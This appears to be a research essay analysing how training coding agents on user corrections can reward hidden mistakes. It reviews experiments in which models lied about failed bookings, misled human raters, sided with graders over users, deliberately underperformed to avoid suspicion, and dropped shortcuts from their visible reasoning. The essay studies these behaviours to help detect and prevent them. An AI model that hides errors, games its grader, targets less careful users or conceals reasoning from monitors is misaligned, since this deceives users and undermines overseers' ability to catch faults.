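Wang and colleagues prove that their method, ImplicitRM, is unbiased if its estimated probabilities for the silent cases equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the log contains only the product of two factors: how often users disapprove, and how often those who disapprove act. A correction rate of 20% could mean that half of users disapproved and 40% of those acted, or that a quarter disapproved and 80% acted. More of the same data won't show which is true. The two factors are also interchangeable in ImplicitRM's equations, which therefore don't determine which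 network learns what users like and which learns when they act. The method did well in tests, but the inaction in those tests followed a rule the team had written, not the behavior of real users.

To separate the factors, a developer needs other evidence, such as asking a sample of silent users what they thought. Signs of attention may also help. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 people questioning chatbots and tracked their gaze by webcam. When this data was added, the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a person preferred rose from 55% to 64%. Some participants barely read the answers. Few programmers would want a webcam on them while they review code, but the editor could record whether they opened the changed file.

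ImplicitRM also assumes that each recorded reaction is an accurate sign of the response's quality, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user may click copy by mistake. Corrections are misleading more often, because users also correct sound work when they change their minds or realise that they left out a preference.

More basically, ImplicitRM is meant to infer what users think of the work, which may differ from whether the work is right. The participants who missed a silent defect and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 approved of the code, so even a perfect version of ImplicitRM would count it as good. A user who never looked at the code has no opinion of it, but the equation still requires Y* to be 0 or 1.

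Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 tasks wrong, and its users notice eight of the mistakes but correct only four. A developer who treats silence as approval would count four mistakes. Adjusting perfectly for mistakes that users noticed but didn't correct would raise the count to eight. Users would say the other 12 results were fine even if asked, so the developer has to find those mistakes some other way.

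## Why can a reward for fewer corrections favour hidden mistakes?

Training on corrections can make unnoticed mistakes more common, because an agent that hides its mistakes can earn a higher reward than one that makes fewer. If the training simply ignored unnoticed mistakes, they would stay about as common as before.

### Two agents that users correct less often

Wrong work that users notice and correct makes up e·d of all tasks, where e is the agent's error rate and d is the users' noticing rate. Sound work that they correct anyway makes up (1 − e)·f, where f is the false correction rate. Adding the two gives the correction rate:

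c = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose an agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong, and its users notice and correct half of those mistakes. They also correct 5% of the tasks it gets right. The correction rate is then 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14. Training could turn this agent into Agent A, which makes half as many mistakes, or Agent B, which makes as many as before but whose users notice only a fifth of them.

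| | Error rate (e) | Noticing rate (d) | Correction rate (c) | Tasks with an unnoticed mistake, e(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| Agent A | 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Agent B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 16% |

If a correction scores −1 and everything else scores +1, the average reward is 0.81 for Agent A and 0.84 for Agent B. Agent B gets the higher reward even though it leaves its users with more than three times as many unnoticed mistakes.

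Even a perfect agent would have a correction rate of 5%, because users still change that much sound work. An agent that made the original number of mistakes and hid them all would have a rate of 4%. Its rate is lower only because the formula assumes that users never make needless changes to work that is wrong. Without that assumption, the two agents would have the same correction rate, and the reward would still not favour the perfect one.

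### How the incentive shifts

The derivatives of the correction rate show how much each kind of change is worth:

∂c/∂e = d − f

∂c/∂d = e

Cutting the error rate by one percentage point lowers the correction rate by d − f points, and cutting the noticing rate by one point lowers it by e points. For the original agent these values are 0.45 and 0.20, so a one-point cut in the error rate has more than twice the effect. But the noticing rate starts higher, so cutting it by the same proportion removes more points. Reducing the error rate by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, lowers the correction rate by 0.9 points, while reducing the noticing rate by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, lowers it by 1 point.

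A habit can earn a higher reward even if it causes extra mistakes. If it lowers the share of mistakes that users notice from 50% to 40%, the correction rate stays below the original 14% as long as the error rate is below 25.7%. At that limit, about 15% of tasks would contain an unnoticed mistake, up from 10%.

The reward for accuracy shrinks as the noticing rate, d, falls towards the false correction rate, f. For Agent B, d − f is 0.15, a third of its original value. When d equals f, the correction rate equals f whatever the error rate, so accuracy earns no reward. If d falls below f, training rewards errors. For example, if users notice only 2% of mistakes, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the correction rate from 4.4% to 4.7%.

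Users could correct sound work more often than wrong work because sound work can annoy them more. If the shop's payment service is down, code that correctly shows an error message may still draw a complaint, while code that wrongly marks the order as paid draws none that day. People can also be very unlikely to notice particular mistakes, such as the wrongly merged classes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

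The two incentives also affect each other. If an agent becomes accurate first, it has fewer mistakes to hide, so e, the reward for hiding them, shrinks. If its mistakes become hard to notice first, it has less to gain from accuracy. Either change tends to reinforce itself, so early training can matter a great deal.

### When the reward works

Rewarding an agent for fewer corrections works if the agent can't influence how often users notice its mistakes, and if users are more likely to notice a mistake than to correct something the agent got right. Fewer mistakes then always mean fewer corrections.

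Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a closely related case, in which an imperfect checker decides whether a model's code earns a reward. They measure the checker's quality by J, the probability that it passes good code minus the probability that it passes bad code. If the reward is for avoiding correction, good work passes with probability 1 − f and bad work with probability 1 − d, so J is equal to d − f. In this notation, their equation for the error rate during training is

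de/dt = −η · (d − f)/σ · e²(1 − e)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The other terms are positive, so the sign of d − f alone decides whether the error rate falls or rises. Careless users slow the learning down without changing where it ends, provided that they correct wrong work more often than sound work.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python exercises and deliberately made some of the rewards wrong. The model's accuracy on new exercises rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for wrong rewards. When the rates of wrongly failed and wrongly passed code both rose from 5% to 40%, the best test score during training fell only from 0.892 to 0.851, though most of these figures come from a single run.

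In both experiments the wrong rewards were random, so the model couldn't learn which mistakes would be rewarded. But users miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 tasks, ten visible and ten silent, and users notice 90% of the visible ones and 10% of the silent ones. Users then notice 50% of all mistakes, the same rate as for the original agent.

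| | Correction rate | Noticing rate | Unnoticed mistakes per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 50% | 10 |
| The agent stops making the visible mistakes | 5.5% | 10% | 9 |
| The visible mistakes become silent ones | 6% | 10% | 18 |

The noticing rate falls to 10% whether the agent repairs its visible mistakes or conceals them, so a fall doesn't prove that an agent is hiding anything. The correction rates in the two cases differ by only half a percentage point. If concealment is even slightly easier to learn, a reward based on corrections may not be enough to prevent it.

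### Habits that make mistakes harder to notice

An agent can learn such habits without intending to deceive anyone. The examples below are invented, and the last column shows whether there is evidence of the habit in real agents.

| Habit | Example in the online shop | Is it documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing error messages | The page says "email sent" after the mail service has rejected the message | Yes, and one comparison found it more often in agents' code than in people's |
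| Using fallback values | The code can't load the current tax rate, so it uses last year's | Yes, but about equally often in people's code |
| Writing confident summaries | The agent reports that it tested the reset link when it only checked that the code runs | Yes |
| Making changes too large to review | A one-line fix arrives with 40 rewritten files | Large changes are common enough, but they seem to cost agents approval |

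The best evidence on the first two habits comes from Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, who wrote a program to scan code for ways of concealing failure. Parris used it to compare 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The agents' files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, compared with 0.242 for the people's. Poor error handling, such as catching an error and carrying on regardless, accounted for 263 findings in the agents' files and 185 in the people's. Scattered fallback values accounted for 33 and 35, respectively.

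Parris suggests that training on human feedback is responsible, because a program that crashes gets less approval than one that returns a wrong result without warning. The comparison is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the two sets of files came from different projects and the study didn't compare a model before and after such training.

Tests are unlikely to expose a suppressed error. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 81% of the Python lines that agents had added inside error-handling blocks were not run by any test. The figure for Java was 86%, based on only 43 lines.

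Misleading summaries are common enough that researchers look for them in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an evaluation of 8,600 real sessions for "overselling success", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* recounts tests by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which models skipped verification steps and reported the results as checked, then admitted it when asked. The tasks were harder and more unusual than most users' requests. The rate of dishonest code summaries also varies greatly between models. Digital Applied (2026), summarising a safety report by Anthropic, puts it at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the newer Fable 5.

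A false summary can also come from a mistake that the agent hasn't detected. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on software that they extend in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed their earlier error. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes tasks on which an agent submitted a solution in all five attempts and was wrong every time. Whether the agent knew about the mistake matters for judging its honesty, but the effect on how often users notice mistakes may be the same.

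Agents seem less likely to learn to hide mistakes in very large changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that projects merge agents' larger changes less often. A reviewer who can't follow a change can reject it, which is a worse outcome for the agent than a comment on one bad line.

### Training on how the work looks

The formula treats noticing as a rate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model what comes before noticing, namely what the person sees and concludes. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method based on people's comparisons, in a setting where the agent has full information about the computer it is working on but the person sees only a log. This partial observability is normal for anyone who uses a coding agent.

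The person reads a log o and forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability B(h | o) to each possible history h. If G(h) is the true value of a history, the work appears to be worth

G_obs = Σ B(h | o) · G(h)

The person tends to choose the work that looks better, and does so more reliably when the apparent difference is large. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened. With enough data, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G and trains the agent to make its work look as good as possible.

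In the main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can stop after the driver, which is worth 1 in total. If it goes on to install CUDA, the result is worth 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails and the log shows the error. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with an instruction that discards error messages. A failure is then worth −4 − r, where r is how much the person dislikes having an error hidden.

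After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver was installed, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there. Let p_hide be the person's estimate of the chance that such a log conceals a failure. The log appears to be worth

(1 − p_hide) · 1 + p_hide · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r)

This is better than the −4 of an open failure whenever

p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent is rewarded more for hiding the error unless the person is more than 83% sure that a short log conceals one. If r is 5, the threshold is 50%. If the person thinks there is only a 10% chance that a short log conceals an error, r would have to exceed 45 to discourage hiding. The table shows the case where the second installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and p_hide is 50%.

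| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Value as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and leaves errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The installation fails equally often with or without the error messages, but without them the person is less likely to notice. An agent that honestly stops after the driver is also worse off, because the person suspects it of hiding a failure.

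Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can go wrong. Both depend on how far the person overestimates or underestimates the work:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference agent, its work looks better and the person overestimates it more on average. An agent that discards the errors is an example, because the person overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. An agent shows overjustification if it reduces the person's underestimation but does less valuable work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

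In their second example, what the agent learns depends on how trusting the person is. The agent has to install Python and then the NumPy package. If NumPy installs successfully, the log normally doesn't show it. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the person would rather not read one. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the detailed log, the agent learns to produce that log if the person thinks it less than 30% likely that a silent log means success. If the person is more trusting than that, the agent learns to skip the installation and benefit from the assumption that it went well.

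According to the central theorem, if the best-looking behaviour isn't truly best, an agent that adopts it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best agent whose work doesn't look best. On average, how good work looks minus how good it is equals E⁺ − E⁻. The best-looking agent's work looks better than the truly best agent's but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the best-looking agent. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

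The theorem assumes that a given state of the computer always produces the same log. It also describes the end point of training with unlimited feedback from people whose choices fit the theorem's model of human choice. It doesn't give the rate at which the best-looking behaviour and the best behaviour differ, or how quickly a real AI model would drift from one to the other. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, the method that can also learn from users' edits. Applying the result to undos and interruptions goes a step further, but is reasonable because those reactions also depend on what the user saw.

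An exception is a person who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, including how often it hides failures. They can allow for the hidden failures, so on average they judge the work to be as good as it is. Few users are in that position, especially when the developer releases several new versions a day.

The experiments testing the theory are small. A program simulated the person, and a standard algorithm found the behaviour with the highest learned reward. In the CUDA example, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the formula predicted, which confirms the calculations for that example. In the NumPy example, the predictions failed in four of the settings tested. Neither result is evidence about real language models or real people. The theory also assumes that the log depends only on the computer's state, but a coding agent writes its own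 account of what it did, so it can influence the user in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

### Allowing for what the user saw

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the person believed had happened. In an early robotics experiment, for example, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. If the developer knows that these people believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval should count in favour of grasping the ball, not of putting the hand in front of it.

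This method found the best behaviour in three of four test settings where ordinary RLHF had failed to find it. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the person thinks they are equally likely, a reward of 11 for each fits the feedback perfectly, but so does a reward of 21 for success with errors discarded and 1 for ordinary success. An agent trained on the second version would discard errors, and more feedback of the same kind cannot rule that version out. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

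The remedy also requires the developer to know what people believe. Small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward, but the proof of this covers only cases without this kind of ambiguity. Nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling beliefs about a few features that matter to the person, such as whether a proof is correct. This work is still theoretical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that belief states written by hand don't carry over to the open-ended work that agents do.

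With the remedy, the developer could learn that the programmer approved the password-reset link believing it was secure, without noticing that it could be used twice. The approval would then no longer count as praise for an insecure link, but the developer would still have to find the defect to penalise it.

### Is hiding harder to learn than doing good work?

One reason for optimism is that deliberately hiding mistakes sounds difficult. The agent has to recognise them, predict what the user will check and arrange its work accordingly. Good work requires none of this and is rewarded whoever the user is.

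A reward for fewer corrections can favour hidden mistakes even if the agent never plans to hide them, as long as some of its mistakes already go unnoticed. Coding agents already make such mistakes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 attempts by agents to write or repair code and confirmed 170 cases in which the result passed the available checks but was insecure. In one, the agent was supposed to stop outsiders from running commands on a computer. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. Nobody had trained the agents to hide anything for this experiment. They all used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

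The initial share of good work also matters. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training strengthens behaviour the model already shows and can't create a correct solution the model never produces. In a simple model of selection, each type of outcome grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. The table applies this model to hard and easy tasks, assuming that users correct 5% of sound work, 10% of silent mistakes and 90% of visible ones. It compares the outcomes before training with those at the point where visible mistakes have fallen to about 1%.

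| | Hard tasks, before | Hard tasks, after | Easy tasks, before | Easy tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 5% | 32% | 80% | 94% |
| Silent mistakes | 15% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Visible mistakes | 80% | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Correction rate | 74% | 9% | 18% | 6% |
| Unnoticed mistakes | 22% | 60% | 6% | 5% |

The optimistic view is right on the easy tasks, where sound work was already common and replaces the visible mistakes. On the hard tasks, the agent has improved, but silent mistakes began three times as common as sound work and replaced most of the visible ones. Further training would slowly favour sound work, because users correct it slightly less often. But training would have to run about three times as long in total for the two to become equally common, and by then the developer might have stopped, satisfied with a correction rate that had fallen from 74% to 9%.

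These numbers are invented, and a real model learns general habits that carry over between tasks. Skills learned on easy tasks might raise the share of sound work on hard ones, but the habit of discarding errors might carry over too. There seems to be no direct measurement of which of the two a coding agent learns faster from its users' corrections, although experiments in other settings have produced models that learned to mislead the people judging them.

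### What if users find out later?

Many hidden mistakes come to light later, when a customer complains, a payment fails or a colleague reads the code. If these discoveries count as corrections, hiding a mistake only postpones the penalty.

A little of this goes a long way. Let g be the share of initially unnoticed mistakes that somebody later discovers and that the developer traces back to the agent's work. The noticing rate then rises from d to d + (1 − d)g, and the correction rates of the two agents from the start of this section become

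Agent A: 0.095 + 0.05g

Agent B: 0.08 + 0.16g

Agent A, which makes fewer mistakes, has the lower correction rate when g exceeds 14%. If half of the unnoticed mistakes come to light, Agent A's rate is 12% and Agent B's is 16%.

This is the strongest argument for training on user reactions, but the discovery has to reach the training data, and a defect found a month later is far too late for a training cycle as short as Cursor's. By then the programmer may be using a different agent, or may fix the fault by hand without knowing where it came from. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of later fixes to agents' merged changes, cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. It also cites evidence that developers modify agents' code less often than people's code, and that they do so more often to correct it than to adapt it. Such fixes could supply part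 of the missing signal, but only for defects that somebody found.

The calculation also assumes that both agents' unnoticed mistakes are equally likely to be discovered later. Some habits make a mistake harder to notice at first and also delay its later discovery. For example, code that discards an error message leaves less evidence for the person who investigates the failure months later. If half of Agent A's unnoticed mistakes are eventually discovered but fewer than a quarter of Agent B's are, Agent B has the lower correction rate again.

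*RLHS* (2025) argues that judging work later also makes people's judgement harder to influence, because they are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about ones they have to predict. For example, a programmer whose customer has lost an account no longer has to guess whether the reset link was safe.

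## Have models learned to mislead the people who rate them?

In experiments, language models trained on ratings from simulated users and on rewards that imitate human judgement have learned to pass off failures as successes. Those models were small and date from 2024 or earlier. Work from 2026 found a related habit in stronger models, which do whatever they believe training will reward, even against the wishes of their users or developers. None of this research used real corrections of an agent's work.

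### The booking assistant

Of these experiments, the one most similar to a coding agent with a silent defect involves a booking assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the assistant handled requests for flights, hotel rooms, restaurant tables and event tickets, but its booking tool always returned an error. The user could see the assistant's messages but not the tool, which is the kind of partial observability that Lang and colleagues analysed. If the assistant mentioned the error, the user tended to give it a low rating.

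The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training, with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO takes separate answers marked good or bad, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Unlike direct preference optimisation, it doesn't need pairs of answers, so it suits the single reactions that real products collect.

A second copy of the same model played the users. After each reply, it assigned a probability to every rating from 1 to 10, and the average rating, weighted by those probabilities, became the reply's score. For example, a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 3 gave a score of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. In each round, the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad. The team trained the model on both groups, collected new conversations from the updated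 model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

Within a few rounds, the assistant learned not to admit the error. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. At other times it acted as if it hadn't tried to book yet and asked for more details. The last two tactics resemble Composer's evasions because both delay the user from judging a result.

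The speed surprised the team, since the model could discover such replies only by chance. The selection step probably explains much of it. Suppose two of 160 conversations contain a lie and both get top ratings. Lies then appear in about 1% of all the conversations but in 20% of the ten that count as good.

Some details of the experiment put honesty at an unusual disadvantage. The booking tool failed every time, which real ones don't. The error message also told the assistant not to suggest the booking after an error, which left it few helpful things to say and may have encouraged it to talk users out of their plans. Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where they expected trouble, because they wanted to show that it can arise rather than measure how often it does.

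The habit also carried over between tasks. In another setting, the model advised simulated users who were unsure about a risky step, such as trying online gambling. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the model more highly. After training on this task alone, the model consistently lied about bookings when tested on the booking task. This is one observation about one small model, but it gives some support to the worry that a coding agent could learn to hide mistakes on one kind of task and then do the same on another.

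### Misleading only the users who reward it

Every user of the booking assistant had the same limited view, but Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In this test, the model played a therapist to simulated users tempted by things like gambling, theft or drugs. Most users gave high ratings for sound advice, while some gave them for encouragement to give in. Notes at the start of each conversation described the user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice.

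An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a false claim of success earns +1 from a user who won't check it and −1 from one who will, while an honest report of failure earns 0. If 2% of users don't check, an agent that always lies averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. An agent that lies only to the 2% averages +0.02, slightly better than the 0 it would get for honesty. The reward for telling the two groups apart is small, but no penalty offsets it.

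A model can also learn to target users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the model learned to exploit the difference even faster. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% of those with users who didn't.

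A coding agent has many clues about how closely a user checks its work, including the user's questions and how quickly they approve changes. Beginners missed far more silent defects than advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so an agent would gain more by hiding mistakes from beginners. Whether real coding agents learn to treat the two groups differently is unknown, and an average over all users could easily miss it. When Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained on a user population in which 2% were exploitable scored the same as the original model.

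### A filter that changed the deception

An obvious precaution is to have another model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. In the booking task, it could see the tool's error. They also told it that the user couldn't see the error, and gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

The filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the judge let many of those conversations through. This could be worse in practice, because a traveller with a non-existent booking will find out by the time they reach the airport, while someone who has dropped the plan may never learn that the tool failed.

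The judge was better at spotting harm in the therapy conversations and in another setting, where the model flattered users' political views. Even there, the model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had passed. The team tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to improve the therapy model's behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it did improve its scores on the published tests.

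GPT-4o-mini also labelled the outcomes of the booking experiment, so the measured amount of subtle steering depends on a model that had trouble recognising such steering under different instructions.

The experiment's main weakness is that its feedback came from a language model instead of real people. A model asked to rate like a traveller doesn't experience the consequences of a mistake, such as a missed flight. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to give exploitable feedback, citing the 2% result. That is reasonable for the therapy setting, where they tested it, but it doesn't show how real customers would rate a booking assistant over several weeks. The models were also small. The team found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still weak by current standards.

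### Mistakes that real evaluators missed

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also fools real people. They trained models with about seven billion parameters on two tasks and paid people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Its reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

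For programming, the team first watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. So although each exercise had 34 tests on average, the team rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests. The correlation between one person's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

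Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could run the program on their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgments. An answer or program counted as approved if the judge was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

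| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Judges' error rate, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

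The share of correct outputs hardly changed, but false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 points in programming.

In programming, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the judges' error rate by 14.4. If the number of correct programs stayed the same, almost all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because approving another wrong program raises the error rate, while approving another correct one lowers it.

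This is the closest available measurement of how much training can lower the noticing rate. The students withheld approval from about 70% of the wrong programs before the model's training and about 52% after it. If an agent gets 20 of every 100 tasks wrong, a drop of that size would raise the number of unnoticed mistakes from about six to almost ten.

The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, including tests the model had never seen. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and they contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests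 but only 26.8% of the exercise's full set. The original model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for work that was actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when their work was wrong. This is strong evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

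In both tasks, the judges had limited means of checking the model's work. Few people can read 5,000 tokens, roughly 3,700 words, in three minutes, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming model was trained directly on simple tests, with no person supplying the reward, so it's no surprise that it became good at passing them. With only ten students, the statistical evidence for programming is weak (p = 0.049), although nine of the ten made more errors after the model was trained. The team also changed its selection of questions partway through the study and reweighted the results to compensate.

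Williams and colleagues see these results as supporting their own, because real people were misled. They argue that user feedback is even easier to exploit than evaluators' feedback, because a model normally knows nothing about its evaluator but learns a lot about a user in conversation.

Deliberately trained deception may also be a poor guide to deception that models learn from human ratings. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It could identify faulty programs from a model trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own models.

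### Stronger models and their graders

Current models are far more capable, and some can reason explicitly about how their work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether a model's behaviour follows what users and developers want or what its automatic grader rewards. The study used checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from one long training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

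These usually coincide, so the team separated them artificially. It made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure of siding with the grader is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

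where R is the share of outputs with feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term covers the copy that believes the grader wants f and the other party doesn't, and the second covers the reverse. If the copies use double quotation marks in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The documents serve to change what the model believes. A preference stated in the prompt might look like a test.

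Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on the more realistic agentic programming exercises, which are closest to the work that users correct.

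The team then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or use the tool to finish the task. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents indicated the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
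|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly kept them when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even when leadership supposedly preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. In one transcript, chosen by the team as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership wanted honesty and reasoned that the grader would run tests. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

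Training a model to cheat on tests can strengthen the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the average gap on one style choice was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 for a version trained to cheat. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These experiments concern an automated grader, and o3 had a strong incentive to learn what such graders check. If a developer trains on corrections, the user's reaction becomes part of the grading. A model with the same tendency would then aim for whatever the software records as approval. That would serve users well when they can see everything that matters, but in the password-reset example the model would aim only for a link that works when the programmer clicks it. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the study, suggests in an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*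 that models form a general idea of a grading authority and orient their behaviour around it even outside training.

Newer models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The Mythos case clearly shows a strong model hiding something from a possible checker, but it is a single incident and doesn't show how often such models mislead ordinary users.

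### Shortcuts that vanished from the reasoning

A developer might hope to catch such behaviour by reading the model's reasoning and penalising any mention of a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

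According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. Those that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

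The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparison run where it didn't take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Like user corrections, the penalty depended on what was visible, so the model could avoid it by changing what it showed instead of what it did. The evidence is only indirect, though, because no user rated or corrected anything. The penalty also applied to the model's reasoning, whereas users mostly react to the finished work and the agent's account of it. Hiding a fault in a working program from someone who wants to use it is usually harder than leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning, which only requires dropping a few sentences.

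### How these experiments differ from real corrections

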